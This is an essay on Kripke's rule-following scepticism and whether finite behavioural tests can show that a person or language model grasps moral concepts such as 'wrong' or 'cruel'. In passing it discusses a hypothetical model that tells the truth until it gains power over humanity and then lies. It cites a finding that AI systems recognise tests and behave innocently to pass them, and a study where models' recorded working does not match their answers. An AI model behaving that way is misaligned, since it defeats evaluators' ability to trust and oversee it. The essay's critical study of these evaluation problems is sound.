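# Rule-following scepticism and whether behavioural tests can show that someone grasps a moral concept

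## Kripke's argument about rules and what it means to possess a concept

Rule-following scepticism is the view that no fact about a person settles which rule they are following or what they mean by a word. The best-known argument for it is in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who took it from remarks in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 201, Wittgenstein describes a paradox in which anything a person does fits the rule on some interpretation, so it is hard to see how the rule could exclude anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke offered his version only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and thought Wittgenstein might well have disowned the wording. Kripke did not present the argument as his own view either.

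Kripke's main example is a sum, but his argument applies just as easily to moral words. If a person or a language model has judged hundreds of actions to be wrong or permissible, do those verdicts show which concept of wrongness they reflect, or even that they all reflect a single concept? The arithmetic example comes first because the right answers in arithmetic are not in dispute.

### Plus and quus

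Suppose Anna has been adding for years but has never added a number as large as 57. (The 57 is arbitrary, but everyone has some such limit because everyone has added only finitely many numbers.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers 125.

A sceptic now tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His suggestion is about what Anna meant by "plus" and "+" until today. Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus, or quaddition:

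- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
- x quus y = 5, in every other case

Plus and quus give the same result for every pair of numbers Anna has ever added, so her past answers fit both. If she meant quus, the answer consistent with that meaning is 5, and her answer today, 125, is a mistake.

It doesn't help her to protest that she never thought of any such function, because she never thought of 68 + 57 either. Kripke concedes, in a passage that Sider reproduces for students in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that he gave himself no instruction for this particular sum. He meant to go on applying the same function as before, but he had only ever given himself a finite number of examples to show which function that was.

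A better reply is that Anna learned a method, not a list of examples. To add 68 and 57, she can count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. Kripke's sceptic then asks what she means by "count". She has counted only finitely many heaps, and perhaps by "count" she meant an operation that gives the usual total unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. If she explains "count" in other words, he can raise the same doubt about those words.

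Kripke grants that all this is "absolutely wild", but his point is that if the quus hypothesis is false, some fact about Anna ought to make it false. The sceptic lets her cite anything she has done or thought, not only her outward behaviour, and allows her a perfect memory of it all. He asks about what she meant in the past only because the two of them need a common language to have the conversation. If nothing settled what she meant yesterday, the same reasoning applies to what she means now.

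Sider puts the argument in three steps. No facts about Anna determine that her "+" means addition rather than quaddition. If no facts determine this, then it isn't true that she means addition rather than quaddition. So it isn't true that she does. Kripke puts most of his effort into the first premise, which he supports by going through the candidate facts and rejecting them.

Kripke's argument does not depend on large numbers. In *Rule‐Following II*, a survey of recent work, Reiland (2024) discusses another of Kripke's inventions, the "tabair", which is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower or any chair that is. If someone has never talked about furniture at the base of the tower, their past uses of the word "table" fit tables and tabairs equally well. Quus and the rule for tabairs are both *deviant rules*, meaning rules that agree with the expected one on every recorded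 case but differ from it elsewhere.

### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact that Anna might cite. The first is that it must pick out addition and not quaddition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition. The *extension* of a concept is all the cases, actual and possible, to which it correctly applies. The extension of "+" can be written as a set of triples of numbers, which includes ⟨57, 68, 125⟩ but not ⟨57, 68, 5⟩. Hardly anyone objects to this condition, since a word would have no meaning if there were no difference between using it correctly and incorrectly.

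The fact must also show why Anna is justified in answering 125, rather than just guessing. This requirement is much less clear. Some philosophers take the requirement to be that meaning is prescriptive. On this view, if Anna means plus, she *ought* to say 125, and a fact about what she will say does not seem able to establish what she ought to say. Others think the fact must guide her by being a reason she could give for her answer.

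Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, questions whether, as Kripke supposes, we must establish what someone meant before we can say how she ought to go on. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos purely by imitation. After 40, the child says "42" and insists that this is what comes next, though she can cite no rule and may not even understand "40 plus 2". Ginsborg thinks the child's claim is legitimate without further justification. If that is right, Anna can say that she ought to answer 125, given her past answers, before anyone has established what she meant by them.

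Reiland argues that the second condition applies to words but not to thoughts. People speak intentionally, so it makes sense to ask what guides them. But thinking of an object as a table can't always be an intentional act, because acting intentionally already requires having thoughts. Paul Boghossian had argued in 1989 that scepticism about words and scepticism about thoughts succeed or fail together, and Reiland replies that this was too hasty. The distinction matters for moral concepts because a tester who asks someone which actions are wrong is using the person's words to learn about their thinking. The first condition applies to thoughts as much as to words, but a theory that fails only the second might still be a good theory of what moral thoughts are about.

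The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the candidates Kripke rejects for the fact that Anna means plus. They are her disposition to give the sum, her working like a machine that adds, the greater simplicity of the plus hypothesis, a special feeling of meaning plus, a mental image, a primitive state of meaning plus that reduces to nothing else, and her grasp of an abstract sense. Her disposition to give the sum is rejected because her dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. With every candidate rejected, the sceptic concludes that meaning "vanishes into thin air". Kripke finds that conclusion intolerable, and the solution he describes replaces the search for such a fact with an appeal to a community's agreement in using words.

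### What makes it true and how anyone could tell

On the usual reading, which Miller defends in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether Anna meant plus or quus. The sceptic asks how she knows that she meant plus only as a way of presenting this argument. Kripke says that even an omniscient God, looking through everything in Anna's mind and behaviour, would find nothing there to determine which she meant. God would have all the evidence, so the failure can't be due to poor access. Miller contrasts this with Descartes's sceptic, who concludes that Descartes doesn't know he is sitting by his fire, since he may be dreaming. That conclusion leaves open the possibility that he is in fact sitting there.

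Ginsborg reads the argument differently. According to Miller, she takes the sceptic to argue first that Anna can't know which function she meant, much as Descartes can't know he is awake, and then that someone who doesn't know how to use a word in line with her own past use means nothing by it. She also objects that the usual reading depends on a doubtful step from "no one could justify this belief" to "there is no fact here". This is a fair worry about the argument, but as a reading of Kripke, her account has to explain away a good deal of what he wrote, since he calls the omniscient being "merely a dramatic device" for denying that there is a fact.

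Whoever is right about the text, the argument raises two questions. The *constitutive question* is what fact makes it true that a thinker has this concept and not a deviant one. The *evidential question* is what observations could justify other people in believing that the thinker has it. For example, bacteria in the lungs make it true that a patient has bacterial pneumonia, while a cough and a fever are evidence of it. Similarly, someone's answers might be good evidence that they have a concept without being what having it consists in. They might also be poor evidence, even if there is a real fact about whether the person has the concept. The two questions are still connected, because if no fact makes it true that a thinker has a concept, there is nothing for the observations to be evidence of.

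### Hume's doubt and Goodman's grue

Kripke's puzzle resembles two older ones. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what entitles anyone to expect the future to be like the past, and answered that the expectation comes from habit. Kripke draws the parallel himself: Hume doubts the link between past events and future ones, and Wittgenstein the link between what someone meant in the past and what they do now. (*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* makes some fun of this. Kripke calls the problem the most radical and original that sceptics have yet produced, and also finds analogies to it in Quine, Goodman, Hume and Berkeley.)

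The other puzzle comes from lectures that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in London in 1953. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) thinks Hume was on the right lines but too vague, because some regularities lead people to expect more of the same and others don't. For example, every word his audience had heard so far came before the last sentence of the lecture, but he hoped nobody expected this to be true of every word they would ever hear from him. His most famous example is "grue". A thing is grue, relative to some future time t, if someone examines it before t and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler version, on which a grue thing is green until t and blue from then on.) Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same stones are therefore instances of both "all emeralds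 are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet people take them to support only the first. Goodman explains this by which words people have actually used to make predictions in the past.

Goodman is sure what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which of them to use in predicting. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, brings out that Kripke borrows the word "grue" for a different purpose. Kripke asks what rules out that Anna meant grue by "green" all along, in which case she should now call the sky green and not the grass. A complete and reliable chart of the colour of everything, past and future, would settle Goodman's worry about emeralds but not Kripke's, because it would not record what Anna meant by "green". *Goodman Paradox, Hume's Problem, Goodman-Kripke Paradox* also separates the two issues, and argues that the paradox about meaning has no consequences for induction.

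Someone who tests another person faces both Goodman's riddle and Kripke's puzzle. The tester has a finite set of answers and wants to know what the person will say about other cases. This evidential question is Goodman's riddle applied to a person instead of emeralds. Kripke's puzzle is the constitutive question of whether there is any fact for the tester to be right about.

### Having a concept, and having it fully

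*Concept possession* here means having a concept well enough to think thoughts that contain it, which can take surprisingly little understanding. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, uses two cases from the philosopher Tyler Burge. One man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Another doesn't know whether a contract has to be in writing. The first can still have beliefs about arthritis, and the second about contracts, which is why a doctor can correct the first man instead of treating him as talking about something else. Bealer says that the first man *misunderstands* the concept of arthritis and the second understands the concept of a contract *incompletely*. The first man's error is in what Burge calls his *conception* of arthritis, meaning what he believes about it, as distinct from the concept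 itself.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to possess a concept. Fodor thinks that having the concept of a dog is simply being able to think about dogs as dogs. In *Having Concepts*, he attacks what he takes to be the mainstream view, that having a concept means being able to sort the things that fall under it from the things that don't, or to recognise certain inferences as valid.

*Determinate possession*, also from Bealer, is a stronger notion. It means grasping one particular concept, with no misunderstanding and no gap that leaves open which concept it is. In Bealer's example, someone's understanding of "polygon" leaves open whether a polygon is any closed plane figure or only one with five or more sides. A test question would be whether a triangle can be a polygon. Bealer says that if the person grasps the concept determinately and is thinking clearly, it will seem to them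 that a triangle can be a polygon if and only if that is true. Determinate possession therefore requires more than competent use, because someone who has only ever talked about pentagons and hexagons may use the word faultlessly without ever having had to decide whether triangles count.

Bealer revises this analysis because what would seem true to someone depends on how clever and attentive they are, and on which questions they consider. He proposes, roughly, that a person who understands a concept determinately could in principle answer such questions correctly by intuition, and that no increase in intelligence or vocabulary would overturn the answers. (He makes an exception for facts like water's being H₂O, which take chemistry to discover.) Critics objected that someone might understand a concept well and still have no intuition about a hard question. Bealer (1998) replies in *Concept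 Possession* that anyone who would still have no intuition, even with the greatest possible intelligence, doesn't fully understand the concept.

This is at least a serious proposal for answering the constitutive question, though it assumes that there is a definite concept to be right about, which Kripke's sceptic denies. It helps an examiner much less, because no examiner can raise a candidate's intelligence without limit, and the polygon question works only if the candidate already has a determinate grasp of "triangle". Anna's case also differs from the arthritis case. If she meant quus, she would have a different concept, and nothing would be wrong with her grasp of it.

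To take a moral example, a tester who wants to know whether a nine-year-old grasps the word "cruel" might describe some cases and ask whether each is cruel: a boy who pulls the legs off a spider for fun; a dentist drilling a tooth; a girl who, hoping to see a classmate cry, tells her that nobody likes her; and a man who treads on a dog's paw in the dark. The tester then compares the child's answers with an answer key (cruel, not cruel, cruel, not cruel). The cases and the child's judgement on each make up her *verdict record*.

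A wrong answer needs interpreting. A child who calls the dentist cruel may misunderstand cruelty as just causing pain. Or she may understand "cruel" but not know that the drilling does the patient any good. So a careful tester includes the relevant facts in the description and asks for reasons. The tester can also check inferences, by asking whether it follows from the dentist's having hurt someone that he was cruel. On the view Fodor attacks, having a concept consists in being able to sort cases and recognise inferences. If Fodor is right, doing these things well can be evidence that the child has the concept, but it isn't what having the concept consists in.

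Cruelty raises questions like the one about triangles, such as whether a person can be cruel by doing nothing, or cruel to something that feels no pain. You can look up whether a triangle is a polygon in any geometry book, but competent adults disagree about these questions. A child who answers "I don't know" may have a gap in her understanding, or may have noticed that the concept is vague at that point. Bealer allows for vagueness, and says that the intuitions of someone who fully understands a concept should reflect that vagueness.

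Suppose the child judges forty cases, agrees with the key on all of them and gives sensible reasons. By any ordinary standard she can use the word. Determinate possession also requires that her forty verdicts come from the concept of cruelty and not from another concept that would give the same verdicts. Her reasons help somewhat to settle this, but she gave them in words like "hurt" and "on purpose", which she has also used only a finite number of times.

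## The sceptic's case against tests of moral grasp

The child's forty verdicts on cruelty fit other concepts besides cruelty, and it takes little ingenuity to invent a rival for any moral word. Take "wrong". Suppose Ben has judged 400 acts, and the one that affects the most people is a factory owner's decision to dump solvent in a river from which 30,000 people drink. His verdicts all agree with the tester's. Now define a new word, wrong*, with a cut-off well above anything in the test:

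- an act that affects fewer than a million people is wrong* if it is wrong
- an act that affects a million people or more is wrong* if it is illegal

(Any number larger than the largest in the test would work as well as a million.) Ben's 400 verdicts fit both words, which apply differently only in cases he never saw. If a parliament lawfully strips two million people of their citizenship because of their religion, that is wrong but not wrong*. If an engineer breaks a secrecy law to warn three million people that a dam is about to burst, that is wrong*, though few people would call it wrong. The sceptic asks what makes it true that Ben was judging whether the acts were wrong rather than whether they were wrong*.

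The tester can go back and ask Ben about the parliament. If Ben calls its decision wrong, he wasn't using this version of wrong*, and the sceptic raises the cut-off to ten million. A case that harmed everyone alive would stop the sceptic from raising it much further, but he could use a date as the cut-off instead, or start counting people not yet born. So a tester can check any particular deviant rule, but no test can exclude all of them, because every test leaves some cases out. Ben may protest that legality has nothing to do with it. The sceptic will then ask what Ben means by "legality", as he asked Anna what she meant by "count".

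### How many rules fit the record

Suppose, for illustration, that only ten yes-or-no features of an act could matter to whether it is wrong, such as whether it hurts someone, whether that person agreed to it, and whether it is legal. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible kinds of case. A rule classifies each kind as wrong or not wrong, so there are 2^1024 possible rules.

If the tester asks about 100 kinds, every rule that conflicts with one of the answers drops out. The other 924 kinds are still open and each could go either way, so 2^924 rules fit the record. That is roughly 10^278. (The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10^80.)

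Each further kind of case the tester asks about halves the number of rules that fit the answers, so asking about all 1,024 kinds would leave one rule. But that only works if the list of features is complete. Adding an eleventh feature, whether the act affects a million people or more, gives 2,048 kinds of case. If every act in the test affected fewer than a million people, the tester has covered only half of them, and 2^1024 rules still fit the answers, including wrong*.

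The same arithmetic applies to a person's verdicts and a language model's. It doesn't help predict the next verdict either, because however many cases the tester has covered, exactly half of the rules that fit the verdicts so far will classify any given untested kind of case as wrong.

Quus and wrong* have arbitrary cut-offs, and most people's reaction is that nobody would ever pick up such a rule. Proxies, features that usually accompany the one the tester cares about, are a more realistic danger because a learner could easily learn one by mistake. If the test consists of thefts, assaults and frauds, "illegal" fits the answers as well as "wrong" does, and so perhaps does "described in disapproving words". Proxies are also easier to detect. A man who reads his sister's diary aloud at a party has done something legal and wrong, and someone who crosses an empty road against the lights may have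 done something illegal and harmless. Two such cases separate wrongness from illegality, provided the tester thinks of including them. Other rules depend on whether a case looks like a test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a 2025 finding that AI systems can recognise a test and behave innocently to pass it.

### Promises kept up to a certain date

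McGinn, in *Morality and the Skeptical Paradox*, applies Kripke's argument to moral conduct. He imagines a man who keeps his promises up to some time t and then starts doing what everyone else would call breaking them. The man insists that he is still following the same rule, and McGinn asks what anyone could cite to refute him. His behaviour before t fits both the ordinary rule and a deviant one that permits what he does later. So does any conscious state, such as a pang of conscience or an inner voice. A disposition to keep promises does not settle the matter either, because what someone is disposed to do can differ from what their rule requires. People sometimes break a promise because they forget it or lose track of the time, without following a deviant rule that permits this.

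McGinn extends the problem to virtues. A person is supposed to have honesty now, but honest acts are spread over a lifetime, most of it still to come. Nobody has thought through every occasion on which they might be tempted to lie. It is hard to say what present fact about an honest person covers all those occasions, and McGinn thinks the same difficulty arises for meaning. He adds that the moral case would have been a good precedent for Kripke to cite.

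He doesn't endorse the sceptic's conclusion, and mentions replies he finds convincing. But he says a moral nihilist would be untroubled by it, having always believed that nothing about an individual grounds moral rules. I think the nihilist would be too quick, if "grounds" covers two different things. The nihilist denies that anything makes promise-breaking wrong, while the sceptic denies that anything makes it true that a person follows the rule against promise-breaking. One can accept the nihilist's claim without the sceptic's, because it can be a plain fact that a duellist follows his regiment's code of honour even if the code has no authority over anyone.

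Promise-keeping is also harder to interpret than a verdict, because a man who stops keeping his promises may have stopped caring about them while still believing that he ought to keep them. McGinn therefore has to add that the man claims to be following his old rule. A tester who asks only which acts are wrong doesn't need to distinguish a change of rule from a loss of willpower, although an insincere answer could cause similar trouble.

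### Arvan on what a language model has learned

McGinn's puzzle concerns the constitutive question. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, addresses the evidential one. He assumes that a language model has learned some definite function, and argues that researchers can't find out which. His Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan 2025), is a short version of a proof he had published in *AI & Society*.

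The argument starts from the range of situations a model might face. Users can type practically anything, and people can connect the model to practically anything, so the functions it might have learned are, for all practical purposes, infinite in number. Researchers observe it in a tiny fraction of those situations. In particular, no safety test has put a model in real control of humanity's critical infrastructure. Arvan then compares two functions. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and from then on to lie whenever that serves its goals. Both are "equally consistent" with everything anyone could observe before that date, so, he concludes, no research could establish in time which of them a model had learned. (The date has passed without any model gaining such power. The argument can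 simply use a later one.)

Arvan also applies this argument to *mechanistic interpretability*, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers who study a network's insides also see it at work in only a limited number of situations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described isolating millions of concepts inside one of them, but Arvan denies that it has done so.

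The sceptic's argument goes wrong when it moves from "equally consistent with the data" to "equally supported by the data". A hypothesis is consistent with the data if the data don't rule it out. How well supported it is depends on how much reason there is, all things considered, to believe it rather than its rivals. For example, a fever, a cough and aching limbs fit influenza and the early stages of pneumonic plague about equally well. A doctor in Leeds who sees a patient with these symptoms should still think influenza far more likely, because she already had good reason to think it far more common and the symptoms don't favour either diagnosis.

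The same goes for Arvan's two functions. If both predict the same answers up to a certain date, those answers can't change how credible one function is relative to the other. One could still be more credible than the other. To conclude that they are equally credible, Arvan needs a further premise, either that they were equally credible before anyone ran a test or that only the test results may count. He defends neither, so his argument fails here. Someone still has to explain, though, what makes the honest function more credible at the start (its higher prior probability, in statistical terms).

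Perhaps Arvan only means that researchers can never be *certain*. That is true, but they also can't be certain that aspirin will still relieve headaches after 2040, and nobody infers that drug trials are worthless. A defender of Arvan could reply that people have long experience of drugs and of nature generally, whereas a language model comes out of a training process that often has results its developers did not intend. This seems to me a much better argument than the one about consistency, and it gives a reason to take strange rules more seriously for language models than for aspirin. But that reason depends on how the models are produced, and further research could strengthen or weaken it, so it can't be part of a proof that research is useless.

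Arvan also argues that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because for every aligned function there are infinitely many misaligned ones that fit the same data. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same pattern among creationists, who count the possible amino acid sequences in a protein, note how few work, and infer that no natural process could have found one. That inference would hold if evolution were equally likely to pick any sequence. But we can't get a probability from a count of possibilities without knowing how likely each one is, and training doesn't make all functions equally likely either.

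In the ten-feature example, if every fitting rule is treated as equally likely, the chance that Ben calls the next kind of case "wrong" is one half after 100 verdicts and still one half after 1,000. No record, however long, would be evidence about anything outside it. That assumption would rule out learning about people, tides and bus timetables as well as language models. Infinite numbers make the comparison even harder to interpret, because the honest function also has infinitely many harmless variants, such as a model that tells the truth in prose until 2040 and in rhyme afterwards.

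Arvan's claim about interpretability has its own problem. Two functions can agree on every output so far and still require different internal mechanisms. A model that will lie after a certain date must have some way of detecting the date, and researchers might find that mechanism or signs that it is absent. Arvan can answer that some component may do one thing now and another later, for no reason researchers can see today. That hypothesis would fit the internal evidence, but he would again need to argue that the evidence supports it equally well. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) makes the more modest claim that interpretability can trace some causal links between representations in smaller models but can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. That is a limit of current research, which can change.

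Arvan's remedy is to treat AI systems as societies treat people, with police, armies and social practices that deter bad behaviour. This remedy seems vulnerable to his own argument, because a system that has responded to deterrence so far also fits the rule "respond to deterrence until 2040".

### Correct sums from incorrect working

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) looked for actual cases in which a system gives right answers without following the rule it has been given. They take Kripke's argument as a criticism of benchmarks, because a high score on a fixed set of problems, even unfamiliar ones, only adds to a finite record of answers. They wanted to see whether a model could form a general rule and then apply it as the problems grew. They ran their main tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 135 million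 and 70 billion parameters.

One experiment used 214 school word problems. In one of them, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each. The model had to write the calculation as a formula in letters, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its formula to a matching problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% when they solved the matching problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. With numbers of the original size, Qwen3-32B got 181 right answers from its 191 correct formulas. It got 90 when the largest number in each problem was raised to thirteen digits.

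In another task, the researchers supplied a geometrical rule, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and asked for a yes or no with the working. They checked the working behind every correct answer. OLMo-2-32B gave the right answer 57.4% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing, and backed it with sound working only 17.6% of the time. The figures were 80.0% and 69.0% for Llama-3.1-70B, and 66.2% and 64.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the gap between answers and working varies widely between models.

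The most striking result comes from addition. Barman and colleagues gave the models a procedure close to the one children learn: add the last digits, write down the final digit of the result, carry if necessary, and repeat with the remaining digits. The model had to record where it stood at every step and then state the sum. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right. In only 24 of those 90 had it carried out the procedure correctly. (A remark in the paper's appendix, that more lenient scoring "still yields no correct execution", is hard to square with the 24. On either figure, most of the correct sums came with faulty working.)

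In the paper's example, Qwen3-32B was asked to add 55,900 and 40,560. It stripped off the digits in the right order but wrote down a zero at every step, whatever the digits were. The final state it recorded would have given 100,000, but on the next line it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its recorded steps.

So a tester who looked only at the sums would have been badly wrong to infer that the model had followed the procedure in the prompt. This is direct evidence that correct answers can be poor evidence of the process that produced them, even when the rule is stated in full. But it doesn't show that Qwen3-32B was following something like quus. The model may well have reached 96,460 by another valid method of addition, much as a pupil who can do sums in her head may invent the working her teacher demands.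 Accuracy did fall as the numbers grew, from 90% at five digits to 39% at thirty-five, but people also make more slips with longer numbers, and nobody concludes that they mean something else by "plus". Evidence of a deviant rule would have to include a pattern in the errors, such as the answer 5 every time a number passes some limit.

These models are also much weaker than the best systems available in late 2026, and the researchers had turned off Qwen3's ability to reason at length before answering. The figures therefore don't show how a leading model would handle a five-digit sum.

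Kripke's argument makes no prediction about anyone's next answer, so I don't think Barman and colleagues are right that the puzzle about plus and quus predicts the collapse on longer numbers. The argument would apply equally to a model that added perfectly at every length anyone tried, because only finitely many lengths would have been tried. For the same reason, a model that passed all the paper's tests of rule-following would only have produced a longer, still finite, record of correct answers.

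The moral counterpart of the faulty working is a model that gives acceptable verdicts with sensible-looking reasons that played no part in producing them. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues gave the name *facsimile problem* to the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from imitation of its outward form. They distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate verdicts, from moral competence, producing them because of the considerations that matter. The worry about imitation is different from the worry about wrong*. Someone who judges by wrong* may reason carefully from a deviant concept, while an imitator may have no moral concept at all and just reproduce what people tend to write about similar cases.

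### Why there is no answer key for morality

Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because everyone agrees on the sum of 55,900 and 40,560. Researchers who test moral abilities can't rely on such agreement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that most studies of language models' moral abilities compare the models' verdicts with a "ground truth", despite philosophers' arguments that there is no definitive one because reasonable people disagree about morality.

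Suppose the tester gives Ben a case in which a government lawfully moves 1.2 million people out of a valley to build a dam. Ben says this isn't wrong, but the tester's answer key classifies the move as wrong. Ben may have made an error by missing that the families got no compensation. He may have noticed this but disagree with the tester because he thinks cheap electricity for forty million people matters more. Or he may have been applying a different concept, wrong*, on which a legal act of this size is always acceptable. If Anna had answered 5, people would have been puzzled too, but nobody would have taken it for her considered opinion about the sum of 68 and 57.

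It matters a great deal which explanation is right. If Ben and the tester disagree about the dam, they are talking about the same thing and can argue about it. If Ben means wrong*, what he said is true, since the removal was legal, and there is nothing to argue about. (How far two uses of "wrong" can differ before people stop disagreeing and start talking past each other is itself controversial, as in the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, about two communities whose moral words respond to different things.)

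The tester can learn more by pointing out the missing compensation to see whether Ben changes his mind, or by describing an illegal version of the same project. Suppose his verdicts on large projects depend only on legality, while his verdicts on small ones don't. That would look like good evidence for wrong*, but a certain political view would produce the same verdicts. Someone might sincerely believe that private conscience is a fair guide to small matters, and that only the law has the authority to decide matters that affect millions, so that large acts are wrong exactly when they are illegal. This person has the ordinary concept of wrongness and an unusual theory about it, but his verdicts would match wrong* in every possible case, including those no tester will ever reach. Burge distinguishes a concept from someone's conception of it, and even a complete list of a thinker's verdicts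 might leave open which of the two is unusual.

One obstacle to testing language models, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of one stable one. An odd verdict may then come from a different standpoint than the verdict before it, and there may be no single rule, ordinary or deviant, behind the whole record.

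Some researchers have responded with tests that don't depend on agreed moral answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes looking for structural conditions on a model's judgements before anyone decides which values it ought to have. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests one such condition, transitivity. If a model treats betraying a friend as worse than stealing, and stealing as worse than telling a white lie, it should treat betraying a friend as worse than telling a white lie. A model whose choices are persistently cyclical can't be ranking acts by how wrong they are, and the tester can establish this without deciding how wrong betrayal is. The paper describes transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral competence. Someone who ranked acts consistently by a deviant standard would also pass.

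## What a finite record of verdicts can support

No test can exclude every deviant rule, but hardly any test of any kind proves that much. A forty-minute driving test doesn't prove how the candidate would drive on every road in every kind of weather. Similarly, a tester of moral judgement might aim to show only that the rival rules worth worrying about are improbable, or might set aside which rule a thinker follows and work out how often the thinker's verdicts could differ from the expected ones. Both aims belong to the evidential question. The second doesn't assume that there is a fact about which rule the thinker follows, so someone convinced by Kripke's sceptic could still pursue it.

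### How often verdicts could deviate

Suppose the tester draws n cases at random from all those a system will face, and the system's verdict agrees with the answer key every time. Let p be the proportion of all the cases on which its verdict would differ from the key. One random case comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent cases all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

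- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If p were higher than this, a clean record would be even less likely. So after n clean cases the tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the deviation rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 clean cases that is 0.1%. For Ben's 400 it would be 0.75%, if the tester had drawn them at random. (The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one tester in twenty would see a clean record.)

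Nothing in this derivation mentions rules, so it holds however many rules fit the record. In the example with ten features, 2^924 rules fit the first 100 answers, and almost all of them conflict with the key on about half of the other 924 kinds of case. But if the tester picked the 100 kinds at random, someone following a rule like that had less than one chance in 10^26 of getting through them without a deviation. The sceptic can reply that this is what happened. He is then asking the tester to believe in an enormous coincidence, which is harder to accept than the bare point that the rules fit. (Anyone who gave all the rules equal weight beforehand would have to believe in the coincidence too, which is another reason not to weight them equally.)

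Random sampling therefore works well only against rules that deviate often. At a million uses a day, a deviation rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 deviations a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the tester would need three million clean cases. The bound is also the same whether the deviations are a thousand tactless remarks or a thousand cases of telling diabetics to stop taking insulin.

The bound also lapses if the cases in use differ from those the tester sampled. If no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the true rate can be at most ten times the bound, which here is 1%. But a kind of case that had no chance of being in the test could deviate every time. A tester who draws only from acts affecting fewer than a million people cannot tell wrong from wrong* this way, because the verdicts of wrong* change at exactly that number. If one use in 2,000 concerns a larger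 act, the test sets no limit on the rate of deviation in 500 cases a day.

Some users make this problem worse by searching for phrasings that get a bad answer, so their requests are far from a random sample. The problem is extreme when a system recognises tests, because every test case then has a feature that cases in use lack.

### Choosing cases on which the rivals disagree

A tester who has a specific rival hypothesis in mind can do better than random sampling. Philosophers of science, notably Deborah Mayo, call a test of a hypothesis *severe* if the hypothesis, when false, would very probably fail it. Three thousand questions about muggings are not a severe test of whether someone grasps wrongness, because a person who judged by illegality or popular opinion would answer them all correctly.

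Take the rival "widely condemned". It is a likely one for a language model, which learns from what people have written, and for a child who learns from what adults frown at. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its article *Moral Development*, points out that societies that once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both. That suggests some cases:

| Case | Is it wrong? | Do the people around them condemn it? | Do most people today condemn it? |
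|---|---|---|---|
| A man mugs a pensioner in a busy street | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a town that accepts slavery, a trader sells a child away from her mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| In the same town, a baker hides a runaway slave and her neighbours despise her for it | No | Yes | No |

The trader and baker cases separate wrongness from local condemnation. Suppose that someone with the ordinary concept gives the expected verdict on such a case 90% of the time, allowing for slips, and that someone judging by local condemnation gives it 10% of the time. Each expected verdict then multiplies the odds on the ordinary concept by nine. A tester who at first thought the rival a hundred times more likely would, after three independent expected verdicts, think the ordinary concept about seven times more likely. The mugging case leaves the odds unchanged, however often he repeats it.

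But the first and last columns of the table match in every row, so none of these cases separates "wrong" from "condemned by most people today". An act that most people today condemn but that isn't wrong would separate them, although the tester has no answer key for such acts that everyone would accept. He can instead ask what the thinker would conclude from surprising news. Suppose a reliable survey finds that most people today have no objection to selling children. Someone who judges by current opinion should withdraw the verdict on the trader, while someone who judges by wrongness should keep it and be appalled by the finding.

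Young children can do something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators found, from the 1970s onward, that young children react very differently to one child hitting another and to a child wearing pyjamas to school. Both acts break a rule, so a child who understood "wrong" as "against the rules" would have no reason to treat them differently. A tester can probe the distinction further by asking whether each act would be all right if the school allowed it.

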